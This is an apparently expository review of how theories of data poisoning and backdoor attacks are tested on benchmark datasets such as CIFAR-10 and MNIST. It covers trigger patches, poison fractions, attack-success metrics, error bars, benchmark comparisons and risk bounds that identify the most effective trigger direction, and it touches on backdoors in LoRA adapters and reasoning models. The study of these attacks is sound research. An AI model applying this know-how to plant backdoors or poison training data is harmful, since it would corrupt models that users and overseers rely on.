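# Testing theories of backdoors and data poisoning on benchmark datasets: experimental designs and what they can confirm

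## Backdoors, poisoning and what a theory of them predicts

Data poisoning means corrupting some of a machine-learning model's training examples to change what the trained model does. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Experimenters have shown since 2017 that such attacks work on neural networks. Fewer researchers have tried to explain them with theorems about how many corrupted examples an attacker needs, which triggers work best and what happens to the model's ordinary accuracy. Theorists usually test these results on small public datasets. How much a test can confirm depends on what kind of prediction the theorem makes and how closely the experiment matches the theorem's assumptions.

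### A patch in the corner

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 of its 50,000 training photographs, none of them of airplanes, adds the same small bright patch to the lower-right corner of each and changes the label to "airplane". Someone unaware of the changes then trains a classifier on the whole set. Only the patch connects those 500 photographs to their new label, so a classifier that responds to it gets a lower training error than one that ignores it. The trained classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs, called clean accuracy, is about as high as that of one trained on the unaltered data, but it labels a ship as an airplane when the patch is in the corner. The attack success rate is the share of patched test images from other classes that the classifier labels as airplanes.

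The corner patch goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The attacker was a contractor hired to train the user's model, who could therefore change the training settings as well as the data. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model or its training data and could only add a few examples. About 50 poisoned faces among some 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%.

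An attacker may also poison the training data to raise the classifier's error on ordinary inputs, without using a trigger. This is called untargeted poisoning, and Chen and colleagues noted that most poisoning research before 2017 was of this kind. Gu and colleagues use "non-targeted" differently, to describe a backdoor whose triggered inputs may be assigned to any wrong class.

To prove anything about a trigger patch, a theorist has to express it mathematically. A CIFAR-10 image becomes a vector x of 3,072 numbers, and the triggered image becomes x + αv, where v is a fixed vector of length one and α is the trigger strength. For a patch of two pixels by two, v is zero except in twelve places (four pixels, three colours each). Adding αv changes every image by the same amount, whereas painting over a corner changes an image by an amount that depends on what was there. The two are equivalent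 for the digit images, where Gu and colleagues checked that the corner is always dark, but not for photographs, where the corner may hold sky or grass. The attacker may also use one trigger strength in the poisoned training examples and another at test time.

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples, here 500. The poison fraction, q, is their share of the whole training set, here 1%. Some theories of two-class problems instead use the source-class poison fraction, π, which is the poisoned share of the class that the attacker corrupts. When the two classes are the same size, q is half of π, which is easy to overlook when comparing plots from different papers.

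### The datasets

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Numbers per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digits, ten classes | 70,000 | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | greyscale pictures of clothing, ten classes | 70,000 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, ten classes | 60,000 | 3,072 |

Small benchmark datasets are appealing largely because training on them takes little compute. Each point on a curve of attack success against trigger strength needs a new training run, and usually more than one. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) averages its neural-network curves over 25 runs. Small inputs also let a theorist estimate the quantities in the formulas from the data, which would be hopeless for high-resolution photographs. Many of the theorems cover only two classes, so experimenters select a pair, such as airplanes and automobiles. In Gu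 and colleagues' experiments, a clean network classifies 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly, which leaves little noise to hide a drop in accuracy on clean inputs.

These conveniences can bias the results. Some MNIST pixels are dark in every training image, which makes them ideal places for a trigger. An attack that succeeds using these pixels has an advantage it may not have on other data.

### Where the theorems live

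Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and picks the class by the sign of the total. If w is the vector of weights, adding the trigger αv to an input changes the total by α(w·v), the same amount for every image. Whether the backdoor works then depends on how far a few poisoned examples can tilt w towards v during training, which one can often calculate.

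The calculation also needs a description of the data, usually a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud around its own mean. In the simplest version, two clouds of the same shape are centred at μ and −μ. Poisoning takes some points from the cloud at μ, shifts them by αv and gives them the other cloud's label. The error rates of a linear classifier then have explicit formulas in terms of the normal distribution. Photographs of ships do not form a bell-shaped cloud, but a theorist can hope that only their mean and spread matter for a given purpose.

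The covariance matrix describes that spread. It records how strongly each pair of input numbers varies together, and it can be used to compute how much the data vary along any direction in input space. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to brighten and darken together, so the variance is large along the direction that brightens the whole picture and small along a direction that brightens one pixel and darkens the next. Low-variance directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with small eigenvalues. Even a small shift along one of them puts a poisoned example where clean examples almost never fall. Both Flynn and colleagues and Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, conclude from their different models that the best trigger lies along the direction of least variance.

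Neural networks are harder to analyze, so theorists study very wide ones. When a layer has enough units, its random initial weights average out, and one can compute how the layer changes the lengths of inputs and the angles between them. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this way that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a wide network. The width they need grows with the fourth power of a measure of how far the data extend, and they assume that training changes each layer's weights by a bounded amount.

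Networks differ in how much training changes their internal representation, meaning the quantities that the hidden layers compute from the input. In the lazy regime the representation stays nearly fixed and training in effect adjusts only how the last layer combines these quantities, so the network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features. In the feature-learning regime the representation adapts to the data, so poisoned examples can produce a feature that responds to the trigger and to little else. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares the two regimes using a linear score plus one squared term, which is about the smallest model that allows the comparison. Adding the squared term to the linear model allows the poison to switch on a trigger detector. Practical networks learn features to some degree, so results proved only for the lazy regime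 should be applied to them with caution.

### What would count against a theory

An experiment can refute the claim that a theorem describes what happens when somebody trains a model, provided the theorem implies something that measurement could contradict. It cannot refute the theorem itself if the proof is correct. Theories of poisoning make five kinds of prediction, which differ greatly in how easily an experiment could refute them.

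One success establishes a claim that an attack exists, such as the claim that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor. Failed attempts are weak evidence against it, because the experimenter may have picked a bad example. Peinemann and colleagues prove the stricter claim that a poisoned example built by their recipe, at or above a minimum strength, works with high probability under listed conditions. If the recipe failed repeatedly with every condition met, that would suggest a mistake in the proof or the code. They report complete success at strengths far below the proven minimum, which is good evidence that the attack is real but no evidence that the proven minimum is close to the smallest strength that works.

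A bound is a value that an error cannot rise above or fall below, and a loose bound is almost impossible to violate. In Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the error for triggered inputs, one term is the model's error on the poisoned data distribution divided by the poison fraction. If that error is 0.01 and a fifth of the data is poisoned, the term is 0.05, and an experiment might conceivably break the bound. If only one example in 50,000 is poisoned, the term is 500, but the error being bounded cannot exceed 1 on most scales. Peinemann and colleagues raise this objection to earlier bounds. A lower bound is equally uninformative if it is zero or below, and if either kind of bound contains unknown constants, the experimenter has no number to compare with the measured error.

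A prediction about the shape of a curve is easier to get wrong. According to Flynn and colleagues, if the test trigger stays fixed while the training trigger grows, attack success rises to a peak and then declines. A curve that only rises would contradict them, but only if the sweep extends past the predicted peak. A sweep that stops earlier shows a rise whether the theory is right or wrong. Even a rise and fall is fairly weak evidence for the theory, since quite different theories can produce one. Predicting the position of the peak correctly by luck is much harder.

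Scaling exponents are probably the most useful predictions in this literature because experiments can measure how far off they are. Seddik and Seddik predict how the trigger strength α needed for a given success rate grows as the poisoned fraction π shrinks. They find α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear model and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning. If the attacker cuts the poison by a factor of 100, the trigger must grow tenfold in the linear case and only about 3.2-fold with feature learning. On logarithmic axes, the two laws are straight lines with slopes of −1/2 and −1/4, so a carefully measured slope of −0.4 would fit neither. Seddik and Seddik varied π between 0.01 and 0.36. As π falls across that range, the required trigger strength should grow 6-fold under the first law and about 2.4-fold under the second. That difference is large enough to tell the laws apart, but the range is fairly short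 for testing a power law, and the exponents strictly hold only as π goes to zero.

The remaining kind of prediction is about how the poison produces its effect. Many mechanisms could produce a high attack success rate, so to tell them apart the experimenter has to look inside the model and preferably change something there. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that seemed to detect only the trigger. Their traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but did have three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding into those neurons by 20 and then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the change. If accuracy had stayed the same, the neurons would have seemed to play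 no part in the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the change affected more than the backdoor.

### Three tests that look alike

A plot labelled "CIFAR-10" in which a theoretical curve fits the measured points well may be a test of the derivation, of the assumptions about the data, or of whether the result holds beyond its assumptions. Readers have to read the methods section closely to find out which.

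Seddik and Seddik's comparison of theory and practice tests the derivation. They estimated the class means and the covariance from real images (the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST, pullovers and coats in Fashion-MNIST, ships and birds in CIFAR-10). They then trained on a Gaussian surrogate for the original data, 10,000 artificial points drawn from a Gaussian mixture with those parameters. The points in the MNIST panel therefore involve no actual handwritten digits in training or testing. Agreement shows that the algebra is right and that formulas derived for unlimited data hold up with 10,000 examples. It cannot show that digits behave like a Gaussian mixture, because the experimenters assumed this when they generated the data.

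Testing the assumptions about data requires training the same kind of model on real images. Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles and again on a Gaussian surrogate, then plotted both results beside the theoretical curve. This comparison helps locate the source of an error. A gap between the theory and the surrogate results would come from the derivation or from applying formulas for infinitely large problems to a finite one. If the surrogate results matched the theory but the real-image results did not, the error would come from the Gaussian assumption.

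They also trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the same two classes with a two-by-two-pixel patch, and found the same rise and fall in attack success. The theorems cover only linear models, so this experiment tests whether their predictions also hold for a deep network. A curve with no peak would not have contradicted the theorems, but it would have shown a limit to their usefulness. The observed peak suggests that the phenomenon extends beyond linear models, but it could have a different cause in the deep network. Finding out would require testing the mechanism inside the ResNet itself.

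## How attack success and clean accuracy are measured

Nearly all tests of poisoning theories measure attack success rate and clean accuracy. The procedure is simple, but some choices within it can change the attack success rate by more than the effect a theory predicts. The airplane attack on CIFAR-10 can serve as an example.

### From the split to the scores

The experimenter first separates the training data from the test data. CIFAR-10 comes with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The test images should play no part in designing the attack, because an experimenter who tries ten patches and keeps the one that scores best on the test set will overstate the attack's success rate. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) avoids this by setting aside a fifth of the training set for choosing the model and studying the attack's settings.

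Next, the experimenter poisons k training images, picked at random from the nine classes other than airplane. Training then runs as usual for a number of epochs, or passes through the data, which the experimenter should fix in advance. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) covers models that several organisations train jointly, each holding different columns of the same records. Some of the attacks it tested worked after one epoch and failed after the next, so an experimenter who chose the epoch after seeing the results could pick a favourable one.

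The trained classifier f then goes through the test set twice, once without the trigger and once with it. Write yᵢ for the true class of test image xᵢ, t for the target class and α_test for the strength of the test trigger. The two scores are:

clean accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ (number of test images)

attack success rate = (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t and f(xᵢ + α_test v) = t) ÷ (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t)

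The experimenter also trains a clean control, a classifier with the same architecture and settings but no poison in its training set, and runs both tests on it. The difference in clean accuracy between the two classifiers measures how much the attack reduces ordinary performance. The control's attack success rate is the clean-model baseline.

Finally, the experimenter repeats the whole procedure with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random-number generator. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small trainable add-ons to language models, uses one seed per run to choose the poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing all three together shows the full spread of outcomes, but not which of the three causes most of it.

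### Why the target class stays out

The condition yᵢ ≠ t in the second formula is easy to forget. Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the attack works on 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images from other classes, which is 3,600 out of 9,000. The remaining 1,000 test images are airplanes, and a decent classifier will label nearly all of them "airplane" with or without a backdoor. If the experimenter adds the trigger to all 10,000 images and counts every "airplane" label as a success, the total is about 4,600, and the reported success rate is about 46% instead of 40%.

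With K balanced classes, counting target-class points turns a true success rate r into r + (1 − r)/K. The error is largest for weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that always fails scores 10%, while a perfect attack still scores 100%. The error is much larger in the two-class problems that most of the theorems cover, where a true rate of 40% becomes 70% and an attack that always fails scores 50%. Seddik and Seddik look for the trigger strength at which the attack succeeds 60% of the time, and they correctly count only source-class points. If they had counted both classes, a score of 60% would have meant a true rate of 20%.

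Some published definitions leave this unclear. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, without specifying whether a triggered airplane counts.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* uses a stricter version, which counts only images that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. This excludes the ships that the model would have classified as airplanes even without the trigger. The drawback is that each model has its own set of eligible images, so two models with different clean accuracies are tested on slightly different images.

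A trigger can cause a misclassification even when it fails to produce the attacker's target label. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, also records robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that still receive their correct label. The attack success rate and robust accuracy can add up to less than 100%, because the model may label a triggered image of a ship "truck" when the attacker's target is a third class. With only two classes, every misclassified image receives the target label, so the two rates add up to 100%.

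### What the trigger does to an unpoisoned model

A clean CIFAR-10 classifier would probably label many pictures "airplane" if a patch of blue sky covered most of each one. A high attack success rate with that trigger and "airplane" as the target class would therefore be weak evidence that the poisoning had an effect.

In the Gaussian model of Seddik and Seddik, a linear classifier trained without poison has an attack success rate of Φ(−S − αTρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S is the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes, and αT is the length of the trigger, both measured in units of the noise within a class. The quantity ρ describes the trigger's direction after the data are rescaled to have equal noise in every direction. It is 0 for a trigger at right angles to the line between the class means and −1 for one that points directly from the source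 class to the target class.

When S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%. A trigger at right angles (ρ = 0) has no effect on the clean model, so the baseline is the ordinary error rate of 6.7%. If the trigger is instead tilted so that ρ = −0.5 and is six noise units long, the formula gives a success rate of Φ(−1.5 + 3), or 93%, on source-class inputs, although nobody has touched the training data. Seddik and Seddik comment that "this is not a backdoor" and state their scaling laws only for ρ = 0.

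An experimenter can check for this by testing the control with the same trigger at the same strength. If the experiment varies trigger strength, the control needs to be measured at each strength, since a baseline from the weakest trigger may not hold for the strongest. Small differences from the baseline mean little. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the attack success rate was 1.7% for a model trained with no poisoned examples and zero for one trained with three.

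The clean control misses the effect of the changed labels in poisoned data, which alone make the model more likely to predict the target class. Seddik and Seddik's formulas include this effect, since their expression for a small poison fraction has a term that remains when the trigger strength is zero. With S = 1.5 and a tenth of the source class relabelled, the error rate on that class rises from 6.7% to about 10% without any trigger. A second control, trained on relabelled images without the patch, would isolate this effect. It matters most when the attack success rate is low, which is often where theories disagree.

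The relabelling barely changes overall clean accuracy. As Seddik and Seddik point out, the poison shifts the two classes' margins by opposite amounts, to first order in the poison fraction, so accuracy falls on the source class and rises on the target class. Reporting clean accuracy separately for each class would reveal the shift without extra experiments.

### Five per cent of what?

Flynn and colleagues poison 5% of the full training set, and they take all of it from one of two balanced classes. That is 10% of the class. With two balanced classes q = π/2, so 5% in Seddik and Seddik's sense would be only 2.5% of the full set. For a training set of 10,000 images, which is everything CIFAR-10 offers for two classes, the figures come out like this:

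| Setting | Share of full set (q) | Share of source class (π) | Poison count (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues' 5% | 5% | 10% | 500 |
| 5% in Seddik and Seddik's sense | 2.5% | 5% | 250 |
| Lowest value in Seddik and Seddik's sweep | 0.5% | 1% | 50 |
| Highest value in Seddik and Seddik's sweep | 18% | 36% | 1,800 |

Confusing the two fractions introduces a factor of two, which shifts the whole curve sideways on logarithmic axes without changing its slope, so a scaling exponent can still be tested. A test of the predicted trigger strength is no longer valid, because the mistake changes the required strength by a factor of 1.41 if it scales as π^(−1/2), or 1.19 if it scales as π^(−1/4).

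If all the poison comes from one of K balanced classes, q = π/K, so the gap between the two fractions grows with the number of classes, and q can never exceed 1/K. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit with an attack that leaves labels unchanged and so can use only images of the target class. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, poisoning an entire class poisons only 1% of the data. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, they could not match the poison fractions of the other attacks at all. If the attacker instead draws evenly on the nine non-airplane classes of CIFAR-10, 500 images make up 1% of the full set and 1.1% of each of those classes.

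The poisoning rate also depends on whether the attacker alters existing examples or adds new ones. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the poison as extra samples added to an unaltered training set, which has 1,500 images in the paper's two-class tasks. Adding 300 poisoned images gives a rate of 20% if one divides by the clean set and 16.7% if one divides by the total. At a rate of 1%, the difference is negligible.

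### The trigger in training and the trigger at test time

Seddik and Seddik use matched triggers, which have the same strength at test time as in the poisoned training examples. Flynn and colleagues vary the strength of the training trigger and keep the test trigger at 0.5. Both designs are reasonable. An attacker can edit a training image freely, but at test time may be limited to a sticker of a certain size.

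The two designs measure different things, though. In a linear classifier, the test trigger changes the score by α_test(w·v). If the test trigger stays fixed, any change in attack success comes from the learned weights w. In a matched sweep, α_test and w both change, and a stronger test trigger can make up for weaker learning. Two correct plots of "attack success against trigger strength" for the same models can therefore have different shapes.

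Wu and colleagues measured how backdoors on CIFAR-10 respond when the test trigger differs from the training trigger, using a full grid of pairings for each type of trigger. They trained with a patch in one of five positions and tested it in all five. A patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. They also varied the strength of two triggers that cover the whole image, one a faint second picture and the other a regular signal. Above a certain training strength, stronger test triggers were more likely to activate the backdoor than weaker ones. Backdoors tolerated mismatches better when the poison fraction was higher. Results for matched triggers cover only the diagonal of such a grid and are a poor guide to the other pairings.

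### Error bars for one model and for many

The triggered test images are a sample, so the attack success rate measured for even a single trained model is uncertain. For an observed rate p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. At a rate of 40% on the 9,000 non-airplane images, the interval is ±1.0 percentage point. A two-class CIFAR-10 experiment has only 1,000 test images in the source class, which widens the interval to ±3.0 points. Cinà and colleagues use 500 test images for each two-class task. If half of them belong to the source class, the interval is ±6.1 points, which is wide enough to hide a modest peak in a curve.

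The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. If the model assigns all 250 triggered images to the target class, the formula gives an error of zero. A better estimate for such cases is that when none of n trials fails, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1.2% here. Clean accuracy also has an interval, about ±0.5 points for 94% on 10,000 images. A drop of 0.2 points is within that noise, though comparing the poisoned and control models' predictions on each image may still detect it.

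None of this covers what would happen if somebody trained the model again. A second run has different poisoned images, different starting weights and a different order of training, and it may end up with a quite different backdoor. Suppose the attack success rate has a standard deviation s between runs and the experimenter averages m runs, all tested on the same n images. A cautious standard error for the mean is

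√(s²/m + p(1 − p)/n).

With s = 10 points, five runs and 9,000 images, the standard error is 4.50 points. Unlimited test images would reduce it only to 4.47, whereas twenty more training runs would reduce it to about 2.1. Papers tend to use many test images but few training runs because runs are much more expensive.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that produce both text and images, calculates each success rate from 1,000 generated outputs. It reports no error bars across training runs, and justifies this partly by the size of the evaluation set and partly by the cost of repeating the training. A thousand outputs limit the sampling error for one model to about 3 points, but they don't show how much the success rate would change if the model were trained again. Cost is a strong reason not to repeat the training of large models, but a much weaker one for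 logistic regression on MNIST.

The evidence is mixed on how much results vary between runs. Wu and colleagues write that attack performance often fluctuates widely when an evaluation is repeated, and they attribute this to the random choice of images to poison. They compared random selection with three deliberate strategies, such as choosing the images a clean model is least confident about. Most strategies did about equally well at a poison fraction of 10%, but they differed noticeably at 1%. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* reports attacks that succeed with one seed and fail with another. By contrast, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds at a 5% poison fraction. For three of them, including the corner patch, both clean accuracy and attack success rate varied by less than 0.5 points.

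These findings are probably compatible. An attack with far more poison than it needs succeeds with any seed, and one with far too little always fails. Between these extremes, a few unlucky choices can decide the outcome. Theories of how much poison an attacker needs concern this middle range, so testing them takes more runs than showing that an attack works.

An experiment entirely outside the region is easy to reproduce but tests little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), every backdoor on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST succeeded between 96.7% and 100% of the time, across several kinds of classifier and three poison fractions. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 points. These results are solid evidence that such attacks work, but they can't distinguish between theories of how many poisoned examples an attack needs, because any theory that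 puts the requirement below the lowest fraction tested fits them equally well.

In the transition region, an average can also be misleading. If four of ten runs give an attack success rate of 100% and six give zero, the mean is 40%, with a standard error of 16 points. Each model mislabels either all triggered images or none, but a reader who saw only the mean would picture a classifier that mislabels two out of five. The attacker has a 40% chance of a perfect backdoor. Plotting every run as a separate dot makes this obvious, as does reporting the share of runs above some threshold.

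The same problem affects the shape of curves. In the first sweep of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, with one run at each poison count, attack success was near zero up to 10 poisoned examples and complete from 25. The paper notes that one seed on such a coarse grid is not enough to distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth one with large differences between seeds, and it reports a later, finer sweep with several seeds. Averaging over seeds can make sharp transitions look gradual. If every run jumps from zero to 100%, but at different poison counts between 10 and 25, the averaged curve rises gradually across that range. It would then appear to support a theory that predicts a gradual rise for each model, even though no model showed one.

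### Four attacks under changed conditions

Researchers began to examine the protocol itself around 2020. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original tests of four published attacks on CIFAR-10 as faithfully as they could, then changed one feature at a time. All four are clean-label attacks, which are harder to carry out than the airplane attack because the poisoned images keep labels that are supposed to look right to a human inspector.

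Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger. They alter training images slightly so that their internal representations in a network match or surround that of one particular test image, which the network then misclassifies. The clean-label backdoor distorts images of the target class to make them hard to learn and adds a patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses training images that have no visible patch but that the network represents much like patched ones.

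For their main tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen pre-trained network or training run, target image and class pair. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so their success rate is a share of trials, whereas the formula given earlier yields a share of test images for one model. The standard error from the ordinary binomial formula with N = 100 therefore includes variation between runs. The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope had used 30 and 50 trials, respectively, always on the same pre-trained models, and the original hidden-trigger paper had shown only ten random class pairs for CIFAR-10. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 with 100.

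| Success rate (%) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, reproduced | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, normalised and augmented data | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Network pre-trained on separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

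The optimiser in the second row is stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for image networks. Normalisation puts the pixel values on a common scale, and augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images. None of these has anything to do with the attacker. The original test of the clean-label backdoor already used stochastic gradient descent, so normalisation and augmentation alone reduced its success rate from 86% to 1%. (For convex polytope under these conditions, the main text gives 19% and the appendix 12%, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.) The table repeats the original figure in two places because the original test already met the condition. Convex polytope was tested on a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor was tested on an architecture the attacker did not know.

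The trigger mattered just as much. Enlarging the clean-label backdoor's patch from 3×3 to 5×5 pixels raised its success rate from 86% to 97%. Keeping the patch at its original size but replacing its picture with the one from the hidden-trigger attack lowered the rate to 2%. A theory that describes a trigger only by its strength cannot explain the drop to 2%, but a theory that also includes the trigger's direction might.

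The most relevant experiment for theorists kept the poison fraction at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images with 5 poisoned to 50,000 with 500 poisoned. If only the fraction mattered, the success rates would have stayed level. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed below 10% up to 200 poisoned images, then rose to 30% at 300, 68% at 400 and 92% at 500. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26% as the training set grew. The standard errors, at most about 7 points, are far too small to explain either change. The results show that an experimenter should report k and the size of the training set as well as q. They do not refute the Gaussian theories, because these attacks do not satisfy those theories' assumptions.

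Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a common benchmark with fixed limits on image distortion and patch size. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, five of six attacks had average success rates between 0.7% and 2.7%. A clean network that classifies 95% of images correctly assigns about 0.6% of them to any particular wrong class, so some of these attacks were hardly distinguishable from no attack. The sixth, a triggerless method called Witches' Brew, averaged 26% across three architectures, with rates of 45%, 25% and 8%. When fewer than five trials succeeded or failed, the researchers calculated the standard error as if the rate were 50%. Their tables therefore contain entries such as 1% ± 5, which look odd but reflect the uncertainty better than an error of nearly zero would.

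### BackdoorBench and later comparisons

BackdoorBench began in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences in one code library. The 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences, and Wu and colleagues report 11,492 evaluations of attacks against defences. These cover four datasets, four network architectures and five poison fractions from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the attacks change labels, so the collection is closer to the airplane example than Schwarzschild and colleagues' four attacks are.

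Without a defence, attack success mostly rose with the poison fraction, but with some defences it rose and then fell sharply. One defence, ABL, picks out training images whose loss is unusual early in training, then makes the network unlearn them. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it picked out were poisoned when the poison fraction was 5%, but all 500 were when the fraction was 10%. Testing at only one of these fractions would have made ABL's detection step look either useless or perfect.

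Attack success can rise and then fall as the amount of poison increases because more poison makes the poisoned images easier to find, not because the model learns the trigger less well. A training pipeline with any filtering step could produce a similar curve.

The choice of methods also affects what the benchmark can show. Wu and colleagues left out methods with too many settings or with results that varied too much under identical settings. This is sensible for a shared library, but the collection probably understates how much the results of published attacks vary. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) used the same toolkit for 122,236 experiments across 288 attack scenarios and dropped one attack because it performed poorly in early trials.

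Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. In their experiments, the effectiveness of a defence varied substantially with the dataset, the architecture and the attack. They also tested models without a backdoor (a poison fraction of zero), because most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss what a defence does to such a model.

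They found that papers report these basic measurements less often than one might expect. About 65% of the defences at artificial-intelligence conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% with clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether a defence removes the backdoor or ruins the classifier. If the attack's target class is "airplane", for example, a model that never predicts "airplane" has an attack success rate of zero.

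## Risk bounds and the best trigger direction

How well a backdoor works depends on the amount of poison, the size of the trigger and the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues prove bounds that involve all three for any attack that adds the same vector to every poisoned input. They conclude that the best trigger points in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest. They assume that the poison makes up a fixed share of the training set, whereas Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example can be enough.

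### The poisoned mixture

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive label 0. The attacker poisons each training example with probability q, whatever its class, by replacing x with x + αv and setting the label to 0. The training set is then a random sample from a mixture of clean data (a share 1 − q) and triggered data (a share q), so existing results on how fast a learning method's error shrinks apply to the mixture just as they do to clean data.

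The model estimates the probability that an input has label 1. Its statistical risk is the gap between that estimate and the true probability, averaged over inputs and random draws of the training set. The theorems cover a wider family of losses, but here the gap is an absolute difference, which keeps the formulas short and every risk between 0 and 1. The poisoned model's risk is R_clean on clean inputs, R_trig on triggered inputs, and R_mix on the mixture it was trained on. For triggered inputs, the correct probability is 0 by definition.

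Unlike the attack success rate, R_trig includes triggered inputs from the target class. It also depends on probabilities, so an estimate of 0.4 on a triggered input adds 0.4 to the risk even though the input gets the attacker's label.

### What the bounds contain

With the absolute difference as the loss, the upper bounds are

R_clean ≤ (R_mix + h) ÷ (1 − q)

R_trig ≤ (R_mix + h) ÷ q

The term h measures how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. It is the probability that a clean input lies at least α/4 from its class mean along the trigger direction v, for whichever class has the larger probability. Where the inputs overlap, no model can be right about both kinds, even with more training data. R_mix is the error from learning on a finite sample. It is divided by q, the share of triggered inputs in the mixture, because in the worst case all of this error falls on triggered inputs, giving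 them an error rate of R_mix/q.

The lower bounds have the form

R_clean ≥ q·C₁·g − C₂·R_mix

R_trig ≥ (1 − q)·C₁·g − C₂·R_mix

Here g is the lowest density of clean class-1 data in a small ball centred one trigger length from the class mean. If clean data are still common there, some error is unavoidable. C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that depend on the clean data, and Wang and colleagues give no values for them.

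The theorems assume that the density of each class falls steadily with distance from its mean. The upper bounds also need a minimum trigger length when the trigger pushes inputs away from the target class. The minimum is four times the distance between the class means, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the line from the target mean to the other mean.

### Why the lowest-variance direction

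For Gaussian data with covariance matrix Σ, the variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv, so

h = 2Φ(−α ÷ (4√(vᵀΣv))).

At a fixed trigger strength, h shrinks as the variance along v shrinks. It is therefore smallest along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. The density in the lower bound falls roughly as exp(−α²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v/2), which is also smallest in that direction. (The published proof tells the attacker to minimise vᵀΣ⁻¹v where the argument needs the maximum, but it names the right eigenvector.)

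Wang and colleagues prove that their choice of trigger direction minimises the bounds on the two risks, although they state the result as minimising the risks themselves. The difference matters because the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For long triggers and a negligible R_mix, the upper bound along a direction with variance σ² falls roughly as exp(−α²/32σ²), and the lower bound as exp(−α²/2σ²). The bounds therefore show that the lowest-variance direction is better than another direction only if the other has more than 16 times its variance.

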